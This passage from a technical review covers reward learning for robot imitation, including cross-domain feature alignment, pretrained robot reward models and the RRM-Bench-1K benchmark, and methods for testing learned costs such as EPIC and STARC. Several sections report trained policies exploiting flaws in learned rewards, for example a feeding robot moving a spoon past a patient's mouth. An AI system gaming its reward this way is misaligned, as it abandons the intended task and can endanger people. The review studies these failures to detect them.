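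Their method trains a policy, and nobody has yet shown that it helps to learn a cost. It would suit kinesthetic teaching in one respect, because the robot records its joint angles during both demonstrations and attempts, and these determine the tilt of the cup in its gripper, though not where the almonds are. At the same gripper position, more almonds will have landed in the target cup in the demonstrations than in the robot's early attempts, so alignment would still tend to remove information about the almonds from the features.

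### Domain information that the classifier misses

The domain classifier can have low accuracy even when domain information remains. The classifier may be stuck, and the extractor can then encode the domain in a form that the classifier fails to detect. Cetin and Celiktutan call this domain information disguising. To prevent it, they train two separate estimators and use the higher value. They also apply spectral normalisation to the discriminator, so that it cannot easily use faint traces of domain information that the estimators missed.

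These precautions may not be enough. *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation* (Choi, Chae and colleagues, 2023) plots the features that earlier methods learned when a three-jointed arm imitated a two-jointed one. Random behaviour should look the same in both domains, but with the 2017 method it formed separate clusters. DisentanGAIL's features also separated the robot's random behaviour from the expert's, although some random motions should resemble expert ones. Such plots reduce many dimensions to two, so they are only suggestive. A better check is to repeat the early-frame audit on the frozen features, using random recordings that the feature extractor did not train on.

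Choi and colleagues add a constraint called cycle consistency. Their method, D3IL, splits each image into two codes, one for the domain and one for the behaviour. For example, given a demonstration frame with a tilted cup and a robot frame with a level one, D3IL would extract both codes from each frame.

1. Combine the robot's domain code with the demonstrator's behaviour code, and generate a picture of the robot's scene with a tilted cup. Combine the other two codes to get the demonstrator's scene with a level cup.
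2. Encode both new pictures. Each code should match the one that went into the picture.
3. Swap the codes back and generate two more pictures. These should match the original frames.

If the behaviour code contained the demonstrator's lighting, it would probably change when the same behaviour appeared in the robot's scene, and the second step would penalise that change. If the code left out the tilt, the third step could not restore the original frame. Like DisentanGAIL, D3IL uses recordings of random behaviour from both domains.

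On a task where an arm with two joints imitated one with three, ordinary adversarial alignment scored −10.7 (closer to zero is better). Adding image and feature reconstruction raised the score to −6.0, adding the image cycle raised it to −3.0, and adding two more terms, including the feature cycle, raised it to −2.6. D3IL also taught a four-legged robot to reach the end of a maze from demonstrations by a moving point. The earlier imitation methods failed at this, as did a standard learning algorithm that received the true reward.

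Choi and colleagues had to train a new discriminator for the reward, because the one in the feature model had learned to separate expert from random behaviour. Reusing the old one as the reward lowered the score on one task from 1000 to 293. The method also has many loss weights to tune, and its features stay fixed while the robot learns, so they may represent later behaviour poorly.

### Alignment without domain labels

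Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, avoid the problem of coinciding labels by not using a domain classifier. They add a contrastive loss to their 2023 method, whose image features come from the critic. This loss trains the encoder to give similar codes to two randomly altered versions of the same short image sequence and different codes to different sequences.

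In the usual form of this loss, the program compares one version's code with its partner and with the codes of other sequences. Suppose the similarity is 2 for the partner and 0 for each of three others. The loss is then

$$-\log\frac{e^2}{e^2+3e^0}\approx0.34$$

compared with 1.39 if all four were equally similar. If the alterations change brightness and colour, features that depend on either will make partners less alike, so training discourages them. The critic's loss still shapes the features as well, and Giammarino and colleagues found that this was important for successful imitation.

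The encoder trains only on the robot's recordings, so the designer has to anticipate how the domains differ, as with ordinary augmentation. Giammarino and colleagues choose alterations for the type of mismatch they expect, and assume that the two domains share the same states and dynamics and differ only in appearance. This assumption fits a new lamp or background, but a hand on the gripper would need an alteration that pastes hands into the robot's pictures. Applying random changes while training the discriminator lowered performance.

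### Translating the images

*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta et al., 2025), a survey of imitation without recorded actions, distinguishes learning features shared by the demonstrator and robot domains from learning a map between the domains. With images, a map turns a picture of the robot into a picture of the demonstrator in the same state, or the reverse. The translated picture still contains the whole scene, so nobody has to decide in advance which features to keep.

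In *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model*, Yang, Zu and colleagues (2026) built a reward this way with a method called XIPER. It needs videos of an expert in the demonstrator's domain and of random behaviour in both domains. The researchers collected 50 episodes per task and domain.

The translator trains only on the random videos. These contain no matching pairs, so the program cannot show it the correct answer for a given picture. Instead, a critic network learns to separate translated frames from real ones of the demonstrator's domain, and the translator $T$ learns to close the gap:

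$$\min_T\max_f\;\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[f(T(o))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{o'}\big[f(o')\big]+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[c(o,T(o))\big]$$

Here $o$ is a robot frame, $o'$ is a real frame from the demonstrator's domain, $f$ is the critic's score, and $c$ is a penalty for each change to the picture, weighted by $\kappa$. Without the penalty, the translator could match the two sets of frames by turning tilted cups into level ones, as in Zhao and colleagues' example.

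A second network learns from the expert videos to predict each frame from up to 16 earlier ones. Yang and colleagues then freeze both networks and train the robot with the reward

$$r_t=\ln p\big(T(o_t)\mid T(o_{t-16}),\dots,T(o_{t-1})\big)+\beta\,r_t^{\text{explore}}$$

The first term is high when the video model assigns high probability to the translated frame given the preceding ones. The second rewards the robot for trying unfamiliar things, with $\beta=1$. The combined reward uses no discriminator, so it doesn't change as the robot improves and cannot come to depend on the remaining visual differences.

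However, a robot might also score well by holding still in a pose from the expert videos, since its video would be predictable even though it wasn't doing the task well. This is one reason to add an exploration bonus. Removing the bonus helped on some tasks but badly hurt performance on others, including one where a two-legged body has to run.

Yang and colleagues made two test suites. The first had eight tasks in which the expert was orange and the learner was grey. The second had three tasks in which the learner had a thicker body than the expert, which also changed how it moved. All learners worked from pixels. XIPER did best on most tasks. A figure caption gives the count as nine of twelve, although the two suites contain only eleven tasks.

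Without translation, the same video reward did reasonably well on the colour suite but very poorly on the body suite. The change from orange to grey is therefore a weak test of translation, and the three body tasks are more relevant evidence.

Domain confusion did badly in both suites. Yang and colleagues rebuilt the 2017 method with a modern learning algorithm, DreamerV3, and stopped training after 5 million steps instead of 10 million because the method had settled on a poor solution early. Another baseline, which used the same translator with a discriminator as the reward, also did badly, so the cause may be adversarial training in this set-up rather than domain confusion itself. The evidence is limited in any case, because the team reconstructed the rival method themselves and averaged the results over three runs.

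XIPER depends heavily on translation quality. Yang and colleagues trained worse translators and measured their quality by the distance between the distributions of translated and real images. A moderately worse translator did no harm on some locomotion tasks and sometimes helped. But when the task was balancing a pole on a cart, a small decline in quality caused complete failure. The robot has to correct a lean of a few degrees, so a translator that draws the pole slightly wrong makes the reward useless. Pouring probably requires similar precision, which would make it sensitive to translation errors too.

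They also applied the reward to recordings of a real robot arm, using expert videos from a simulator. The translator removed cables and other hardware that the simulator doesn't show from the images, and the reward closely tracked the true task reward on random episodes. They have not yet used the reward to train a policy on a real robot.

### Data and assumptions

| Route | Data needed besides expert demonstrations | What has to hold |
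|---|---|---|
| Domain confusion (2017) | Failed attempts in the demonstrator's domain, the robot's attempts | Task-related content is about equally common in both domains |
| Information limits (DisentanGAIL) | Random behaviour in both domains, the robot's attempts | Random behaviour makes similar progress on the task in both |
| Cycle consistency (D3IL) | Random behaviour in both domains, the robot's attempts | Domain and behaviour can be separated and recombined |
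| Contrastive learning | The robot's attempts | The chosen image changes cover the real difference |
| Alignment by state | Images with known states from both domains, expert actions in one | The dynamics are the same, and the states include what matters |
| Translation (XIPER) | Random behaviour in both domains, the robot's attempts | The translator stays accurate on expert-like behaviour |

A team that teaches the robot by guiding its arm can reuse the test recordings proposed earlier, in which the teacher moves the arm without pouring and the robot repeats the motions alone. These recordings provide random behaviour in both domains, which makes three of these approaches possible. With XIPER, the translator would have to add a hand to every image of the robot, which is feasible if the hand always holds the arm in the same place.

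But random motion may never include a cup tipping at the right spot or almonds falling into it. Yang and colleagues list this lack of coverage as a limitation for precise, long tasks. A translator trained without images of almonds in the air could leave them out of its output, and the reward would then not reflect the spill. The team could add clumsy pours to both the demonstrator and robot recordings, with about the same share of spills in each, so that spilled almonds don't indicate which set an image came from.

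## Using a reward model pretrained on many robots

Instead of fitting a cost for a new task, a team can now often use a reward model, which is a network that others have trained on recordings of many tasks. The model takes a video of the robot and a written instruction, such as "pour the almonds into the cup", and returns a score. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveys 114 methods of this kind.

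Most of these reward models learn from grades, rankings or the order of frames instead of comparing demonstrations with on-policy samples, so they are not inverse reinforcement learning in the strict sense and need no samples from the robot that will use them. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* adds that a score learned this way can assess an execution that does not resemble the demonstrator's. Training these models does not require estimating a partition function, but somebody has to choose the labels, and the reward inherits any assumptions behind them.

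The three models below all start from Qwen3-VL, an openly available vision-language model trained on large collections of images and text to answer questions about pictures.

### Grades, comparisons and frame order

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to grade a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Most of the videos came from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. These are successes, so all got a 5. Others came from RoboArena, where people score the attempts of robot policies, including natural failures.

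They created more examples of failure from successful ones in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot earns partial credit if the new instruction is to place the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. The second keeps the instruction and cuts the video short. After automatic checks, this gave 45,072 training examples.

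Changing the instruction is a good way to keep the network from relying on incidental visual details. The same frames appear with both high and low scores, so a lamp or a sleeve in the image cannot predict the score. The network could still rely on the wording if the invented instructions are phrased differently from the real ones.

On 2,831 test episodes that people had checked, the larger RoboReward model was off by 0.665 grades on average, compared with 0.892 for the Qwen model it started from. Training the smaller model without the manufactured failures raised its error from 0.845 to 1.450. That comparison overstates the benefit of the method, because much of the test set contains failures made in the same way. On the RoboArena part of the test set, the error was 0.806 when training included the manufactured failures and 0.797 when it did not.

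RoboReward's grades were good enough to train a real arm on two new tasks. The starting policy moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5% of trials and opened a drawer in 10%. Reinforcement learning raised these success rates to 50% and 80% with RoboReward's grades, and to 75% and 90% with a person's verdicts. Each figure comes from 20 trials.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, also wanted to learn from failed attempts, for which nobody knows the right score at each frame. Their data contain more than a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms, along with human videos and simulations. In a successful demonstration, the target for frame $t$ of $T$ is simply $t/T$. The network also sees pairs of videos and predicts which one does the task better. If $h$ is its output in favour of the better video, the loss is

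$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-h}}$$

which is 0.69 when the network is undecided ($h=0$) and 0.13 at $h=2$. A pair can be a success and a failure at the same task, or videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one. It can also be a demonstration and a version of it that runs partly backwards. Every video in a pair has eight frames, so its length cannot reveal which is better.

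The next table shows what the comparisons added, on new recordings from three institutions. The first measure, value-order correlation, is the correlation between a model's scores and elapsed time in successful videos. The second, Kendall's tau, measures how well the final scores match the true order of failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Training signal | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts | Gap between successes and failures |
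|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The ranking of attempts improved greatly, but the value-order correlation hardly changed, so a team that looked only at the correlation would have seen no reason to collect failures.

In reinforcement learning on a real arm, Robometer raised success on a one-stage task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its top grade when the robot had picked up the wrong object.

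Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, rely on frame order alone. They took episodes from 24 sources, including robots, people's hands and simulators, sampled eleven frames from each, at 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% of its duration, and used that percentage as the progress label. They trained one model to estimate progress, another to compare two frames, and a third to judge whether the task is complete.

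The progress model's score was within 0.2 of the label for 50.6% of test frames, and its average error was 0.302. If the test labels are spread evenly over the eleven values, as in training, a model that always output 0.5 would be within 0.2 of the label for 45.5% of frames and have an average error of 0.273. So the progress model predicted the time label poorly, though this is not necessarily a fault, because time is an imperfect measure of progress.

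Its scores were still useful. On simulated tasks, they raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for the simulator's own reward. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per condition, so a three-point difference could be chance. The results on real robots are stronger. For each of four tasks, they used the model to score 60 recorded attempts and retrained the policy mainly on the best ones. Success rose on all four tasks, including from 46.7% to 61.7% for opening a drawer and from 8.3% to 88.3% for pulling out a tissue. Using scores from the original Qwen model instead raised success on the tissue task even more, to 95%, but lowered it on the drawer task to 18.3%.

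### Which accidental associations this removes

The teacher's hand has surprisingly little effect on rewards learned from progress labels, for the same reason it has little effect on the stage rewards of Sermanet and colleagues. Both methods contrast early and late frames of the same video, so anything that stays constant throughout, such as the hand being visible, doesn't help tell the frames apart.

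Varied training data helps the network ignore irrelevant changes during an episode, such as a shadow that the teacher casts while tipping the cup. Few tasks across the 24 data sources have such a shadow, so detecting it does little to improve the network's predictions. The evidence for this is indirect, but Robometer's test recordings included three kinds of robot absent from its training data.

Comparing successes with failures could bring back a form of the old problem. If people operated the robot in most of the successes and learned policies produced most of the failures, the network could learn to recognise a human operator's style. This is possible with Robometer because its failures include policy rollouts, although the pairs made from a single demonstration don't contain this cue.

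### Elapsed time as a substitute for progress

Elapsed time is harder to remove, because it rises along with progress in nearly every successful demonstration. Let $p_t$ be the true state of the task, from 0 to 1, and suppose that a reward model outputs a blend of this state and a clock:

$$\hat p_t=(1-a)\,p_t+a\,\frac{t}{T}$$

In a demonstration that advances steadily, $p_t=t/T$, so the output matches the label for every value of $a$. Steady demonstrations therefore leave $a$ underdetermined, however many are added. The value of $a$ matters when a robot does not advance steadily. If the robot stops halfway through a pour and never resumes, the model's final output is 0.5 with $a=0$ and 1 with $a=1$.

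A network that receives the video so far can estimate the elapsed time from the number of frames. One that receives a single image can use whatever tends to happen late, such as the arm returning to its resting position. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) describes the same problem in robot policies with memory. In demonstrations, elapsed time alone predicts how many repetitions of a task are complete. There are also almost no idle stretches, so training never penalises a policy for using elapsed time to measure progress.

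Real demonstrations are not perfectly steady, which makes some of the labels wrong. *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026) points out that when a demonstrator hesitates or overshoots, a later frame can be physically farther from success. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *UR-VC*, give the example of a robot that smooths a garment and then loses its grip, so that the wrinkles return. Over any $H$ frames, the label rises by

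$$\frac{t+H}{T}-\frac{t}{T}=\frac{H}{T}$$

The labels are computed by assuming steady progress, so in a 200-frame episode every ten frames are labeled as 0.05 of progress, whether the robot smooths the cloth or crumples it. The hinge penalty of 2016 was also based on this assumption, but it was only one term in a loss.

### RRM-Bench-1K

Separating progress from elapsed time requires recordings in which the two diverge. Liang, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark of such recordings, RRM-Bench-1K, in November 2026. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of real robot, so the failures arose naturally. Annotators marked each completion, failed attempt and loss, and a program turned the marks into a task-state score that falls when the robot undoes something. The annotators also recorded whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. The benchmark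 also has four suites of contrasting cases, each of which separates the task from something that usually accompanies it.

| Suite | Example | What a faithful score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Action and effect | The robot wipes the table, but the stain remains | Stay below the score of a successful wipe |
| Constraints | The robot puts an object in the wrong basket | Stay below the score of a correct placement |
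| Reversal | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over | Fall |
| Visibility | The camera misses the decisive moment | Abstain or become less certain |

They tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, 7 general vision-language models, and 1 model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. As a control, they added a "model" that ignores the video and outputs only elapsed time.

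The next table gives results for some of them from a single camera. The last column gives each model's F1 score for detecting falls in the task state from one second to the next. The score is high only if the model detects most falls and most of the falls it predicts are real.

| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Ranking of attempts | Detection of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
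| RoboReward, 4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Large Reward Models, progress, 8B | 0.198 | 0.157 | 0.136 |
| Flora-Rewarder, 27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| VLAC-Cut, 30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole sequence | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole sequence | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

The clock gets a perfect value-order correlation, higher than any real evaluator, without using any image data. The measure can also penalise a better model. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* notes that when a model correctly lowers its score during a mistake, its scores no longer follow the order of the frames.

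No evaluator reliably detected falls in the task state. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best score in the last column but detected only 24% of the falls. RoboReward detected 4%, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register small changes. The task state rose in 90.2% of the scored transitions, so a model that always answers "rising" gets an F1 of 0.949 for rises and 0 for falls, an average of 0.474. Half of the specialised models scored below this average when using a single camera.

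These numbers somewhat overstate the problem. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, where the labelling program withdrew temporary credit. A model that never gave that credit would have none to withdraw. Only 66 of the 1,702 falls followed the loss of something the robot had actually achieved. Robometer detected 55% of those and RoboReward detected none, but all 66 came from just seven executions.

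Wrong placements are more worrying for anyone who wants to use the score as a reward. General models predict a fall in completion far more often than usual when a robot drops an object, but rarely do so when it carefully puts the object in the wrong place. Given the whole sequence, they caught at most 6% of the falls caused by wrong placements, and in one video of a product going into the wrong basket, the score from Claude Opus 5.5 rose to full completion. Some specialised models did better, but none caught more than half. A model has to compare the destination with the instruction to recognise the error, because the motion itself looks like success.

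*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a comparison of three reward models with human judgements of real robot attempts. The models' rankings matched human judgements on 72 to 77% of pairs for picking and placing objects, but only on 52 to 62% for using tools. In one video, a robot pours nuts from a cup and some land outside the plate. The scores from two of the three models kept rising during the spill, which suggests that the almonds would still be a difficult test.

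When the decisive evidence was hidden from view, accuracy fell for 24 of 26 evaluators, and none had a way to indicate that the evidence was insufficient. This was partly due to the test, because the prompt for comparing two frames required the general models to answer "closer" or "further", with no option to abstain. With this prompt, six of the seven general models reported progress in 55 to 99% of transitions on views that showed nothing of the task. When they scored a whole sequence instead, their scores stayed nearly constant, which is sensible. Adding cameras helped several models. Five specialised models judged an execution more accurately from a poor main view with two other views than from a good view alone.

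Within each series of models, the larger checkpoint changed the average F1 for rises and falls only slightly, by between −0.007 and +0.027.

The benchmark also gives good reasons to use these models. Liang, Lin and colleagues checked in 28 tasks whether the execution with the highest final score was also the most complete. It was in 85% of cases for GPT-6.1 Sol and 75% for Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice. Filtering worked even better when they kept only the top-scoring 10% of executions. All of those chosen by Robometer were fully complete, as were 93% of those chosen by RoboReward, compared with 47% for a random selection.

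RoboReward can therefore be very good at identifying successful recordings but very bad at detecting setbacks. Identifying successes is enough for choosing which attempts to copy, as Wu and colleagues did. Using the score as a reward at every step requires detecting setbacks too, and a policy trained on that reward will also tend to exploit the model's errors.

### Attempts to separate time from progress

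One possible fix is to hide the order of the frames. GVL, an earlier method, gives a vision-language model a video's frames in random order and asks how complete the task is in each. The benchmark tested this fairly directly by using the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in three ways. Detection of falls was 0.240 with shuffled frames, 0.305 with the frames in order and 0.329 when the model compared two neighbouring frames. The prompts also differed, but shuffling evidently did not solve the problem. It stops the model from relying on a frame's position in the video, but it also removes the information about what happened just before.

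Robometer's training clips include demonstrations that play forwards for a while and then backwards. The labels fall during the backwards part, so a later frame does not always have a higher label. But a reversed pour, in which almonds fly up from the target cup into the robot's, does not look like a real spill. A network could learn to recognise such impossible motion and still fail to detect almonds falling on the table.

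UR-VC corrects the time labels before any model learns from them. For each frame, it searches other episodes for similar-looking states, using at most one frame per episode, and averages their time labels. For example, if a frame of wrinkled cloth comes 60% of the way through its episode, its original label is 0.6. If its matches in three other episodes have labels of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5, its new label is 0.45. On 150 episodes of cloth folding, the corrected labels showed a clear drop in progress for 13.4% of frames. But the method considers only matches within 0.3 of the original label, so a frame 90% of the way through an episode still gets a label of at least 0.6, even if the robot has just ruined all its work.

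*Event2Reward* (2026) keeps the time labels but adds constraints on whether progress rises, holds steady or falls within a recording.

Real mistakes are harder to collect, but they show what a setback looks like. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* introduces a dataset of 3,156 robot episodes, 263 of which contain a marked mistake followed by recovery. During a mistake, the progress label falls as fast as it had been rising, or more slowly if it would otherwise drop below zero. If progress had been rising by 0.01 per frame and stood at 0.5, a mistake lasting 20 frames lowers it to 0.3. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much it undoes, so quickly dropping a full cup would lower the label very little. On a bottle-handling task, the average error against these labels was 0.033 for the paper's model and 0.035 for an earlier one. Both models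 were trained on the falling labels, so the comparison does not show how much the labels contributed.

VLAC-Cut, which was also trained on failures and recoveries with progress labels that can decrease, was the best of the specialised models at detecting drops in progress in the single-camera test. It still detected only 15% of the cases where the robot lost something it had already achieved, and it scored half of the failed executions in the first two suites as highly as a typical success. Tian and colleagues argue that the field needs far more recordings of bad behaviour, because robotics datasets usually filter it out.

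A team can improve a pretrained reward model by fine-tuning it on failures and corrections. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues fine-tuned Robometer on 11,000 such trajectories, which raised its score for ranking attempts from 0.44 to 0.80. The original Qwen model reached only 0.10 after the same training. For the almond task, the most useful recordings to add would be spills, long pauses with the cup half tipped, and neat pours into the wrong cup.

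## Testing a learned cost before relying on it

A learned cost function or fine-tuned reward model turns images into a number. Five tests help show whether that number reflects how well the task is being done. The easiest uses existing recordings, and the most demanding requires training a new policy from scratch.

### Scores on new demonstrations

The first test is to compare the learned cost of the training demonstrations with that of held-out ones. In the TRAIL experiments, 25 held-out demonstrations were enough to show that a discriminator had memorised its training set. Holding out a whole day of recording as well as single episodes also helps, because a cost that relies on the daylight may look sound on other episodes from the same afternoon. The comparison can't detect reliance on something that all the demonstrations share, such as a teacher's hand, and it doesn't test motions that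 nobody recorded.

A learned reward can be badly wrong about motions that the recordings don't contain, even when the test data include failures. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on pairs of simulated trajectories, some good and some made worse by random actions. They used a known true reward to label the better trajectory in each pair. The networks took positions, speeds and forces as input, not images, and the largest training set held 52,326 pairs. Tien and colleagues then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

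| Task | Learned reward picks the better of two new trajectories | Success, policy trained on the learned reward | Success, policy trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, a robot brings a spoon to a patient's mouth. Nearly all the recorded motions approached from the front, where the signed difference between the spoon's position and the mouth's predicts the true reward as well as the distance does. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so it kept rising after the spoon had passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because speed and true reward were slightly correlated in the training data.

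More data did not reliably help. In the reaching task, increasing the data from 780 pairs to 52,326 raised accuracy on new pairs from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the policy's average true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) state the general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a reward can fit its training data closely and still lead to a policy with high regret. Regret is the amount of true reward that a policy loses because it was trained on the learned reward. This can happen because training a policy changes which frames occur, and it favours the ones where the learned reward is too high. Suppose a learned reward is exact except when the gripper is close to the lens, where it is 10 too high, and the gripper is that close in one of every thousand collected frames. The average error on the collected data is 0.01, but a policy that learns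 to hold the gripper at the lens gets an error of 10 in every frame.

### Changing one thing in the picture

The next test is to change one thing in a scene and score the scene again. The position of the target cup should affect how the cost ranks two pours, but lighting, extra objects and the gripper's colour should not.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used edited images to test what a reward network had learned. In their simplest task, an agent moves through a grid to a goal block and gets a reward of 1 for covering it. They trained the network on 11-by-11 grey images labelled with the correct reward, which is easier than learning from demonstrations. On ordinary images, its output closely matched the true reward. When they removed the goal block, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second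 goal, the output was close to 0, although the agent was covering the first. The network had learned to give a high reward when no goal block was visible, which works on ordinary images because the agent hides the block by covering it.

Michaud and colleagues decided which edits to try by blurring one region of the image at a time and recording how much the output changed. In the Atari game Breakout, the ball's position mattered most. In Seaquest, the most important region was the score display, which changes when the player earns a point. A robotics team could use the same method to check whether its learned cost depends on the cup or on a corner of the table.

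A change in the score does not prove that the cost is bad. In a grid with two goals, the faulty network output about 0 on a goal and slightly less elsewhere, so a policy trained on it did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues point out that the network would fail badly if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would go to that object instead.

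It is therefore better to score a good and a bad pour under both conditions and compare the difference in cost between them in each. In this made-up example, replacing a lamp affects the total cost in one of two ways.

| Lighting | Good pour | Spilled pour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old lamp | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| New lamp, harmless effect | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| New lamp, harmful effect | 10 | 11 | 1 |

If every pour costs 6 more, their ranking stays the same, and the robot can exploit the shift only if it can change the lighting itself. If the gap between good and bad pours shrinks to 1, the cost barely distinguishes them.

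Testing whether the learned cost depends on seeing the teacher's hand requires a physical trial. The robot repeats one of its own bad pours while a person rests a hand on its arm without guiding it. If the cost is lower than it was without the hand, the network has learned to detect the hand, and possibly little else.

Such tests cover only the changes somebody thought of. For example, nobody would have thought to test the feeding reward with a spoon behind the patient's head until they had seen the robot put it there.

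### Distance from a known reward

In a simulator, or on a bench with a scale under the cup, a team may have a true reward to compare with. Subtracting one reward from the other is misleading, because two rewards can differ by potential shaping and still make the same policy optimal. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that ignores such differences. It first replaces each reward $R$ with a standard version:

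$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random and independently. Adding a potential to the reward changes the bracketed terms by exactly enough to cancel it. EPIC then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard versions over a chosen set of transitions and defines the distance as $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. This distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones.

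The earlier two-state example, with a discount of 0.5 and both states equally likely in the random draws, shows the effect.

| Transition | True reward | Shaped reward | Standard version of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −1 | 0.25 |

The raw rewards have a correlation of −0.76 over these three transitions, so they look nearly opposite, but their EPIC distance is 0.

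The calculation also uses the reward for going from B to A, which is impossible in this world. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside its training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. The distance proposed in that paper, DARD, draws the next states from the real dynamics. This is less of a problem for a cost that scores one frame at a time. If $R$ depends only on $s$, the formula reduces to $\gamma\,(R(s')-\mathbb{E}[R(S)])$, and EPIC correlates the two rewards' scores for the same frames.

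Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC in a maze where a point must get around a wall. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward over two sets of transitions, and the average true returns of the policies. Returns closer to zero are better. Gleave and colleagues designed the last reward, Mirage, to make the distance misleading. It equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

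| Reward | Distance, random motion | Distance, random and expert motion | Policy learned along with the reward | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from true values | 0.036 | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, state only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
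| The same, state and action | 0.776 | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

How well a distance compares rewards depends on the transitions used to compute it. Random motion seldom reaches the remote spot, so Mirage looks better than any learned reward when only random transitions are used. Adding expert motion, which gets the point around the wall, reveals the difference.

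Gleave and colleagues also prove a limit on regret:

$$\text{regret}\le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

Here $K$ measures how much more often some transition occurs under the optimal policies than in the chosen set. At a discount of 0.99 and a distance of 0.026, the limit is about $42K$ times the typical size of the reward. With ten states, four actions and even coverage, $K$ can be as high as 400, which makes the limit far larger than any possible regret. The result is reassuring mainly because the limit goes to zero as the distance does.

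In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) criticise this limit because it scales with the size of the reward and not with the gap between the best and worst policies. Their family of distances also removes differences in how a reward divides the same average among an action's possible outcomes, which cannot affect behaviour in a given environment. They prove that a STARC distance limits the worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low regret. Over 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random worlds, a STARC distance correlated with regret at 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

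The extra step ties STARC to one set of dynamics. As in the earlier example of a pour that lands half the time, two rewards may be equivalent for a shaky gripper but not for a steady one, so a team that plans to change the robot should compute STARC with the new robot's dynamics. The proofs also require a finite number of states, and estimates in continuous tasks are noisy. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, which should have been 0. They estimated 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the opposite reward, so the estimates still ranked the three rewards correctly.

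Tien and colleagues show that a learned reward's measured accuracy depends heavily on which states are used to test it. Over the states in its training data, a large reward network had an EPIC distance of 0.210 from the true reward, slightly better than the 0.233 of a smaller network. Over the states that the trained policies visited, the distance was 0.707 for the large network and 0.598 for the smaller one. A distance of 0.707 is the value for a reward that has no correlation with the true one. Testing a reward on the states a trained policy visits requires training a policy first.

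### Training a new policy on the frozen cost

Re-optimisation trains a new policy from scratch on the frozen cost. With the 2016 pouring cost, this reduced the share of almonds in the cup to 34%. The drop was more extreme in the maze. The policies learned alongside the two adversarial rewards did as well as the policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on those same rewards failed in the same maze. The original policies' success therefore did not show that the rewards were sound.

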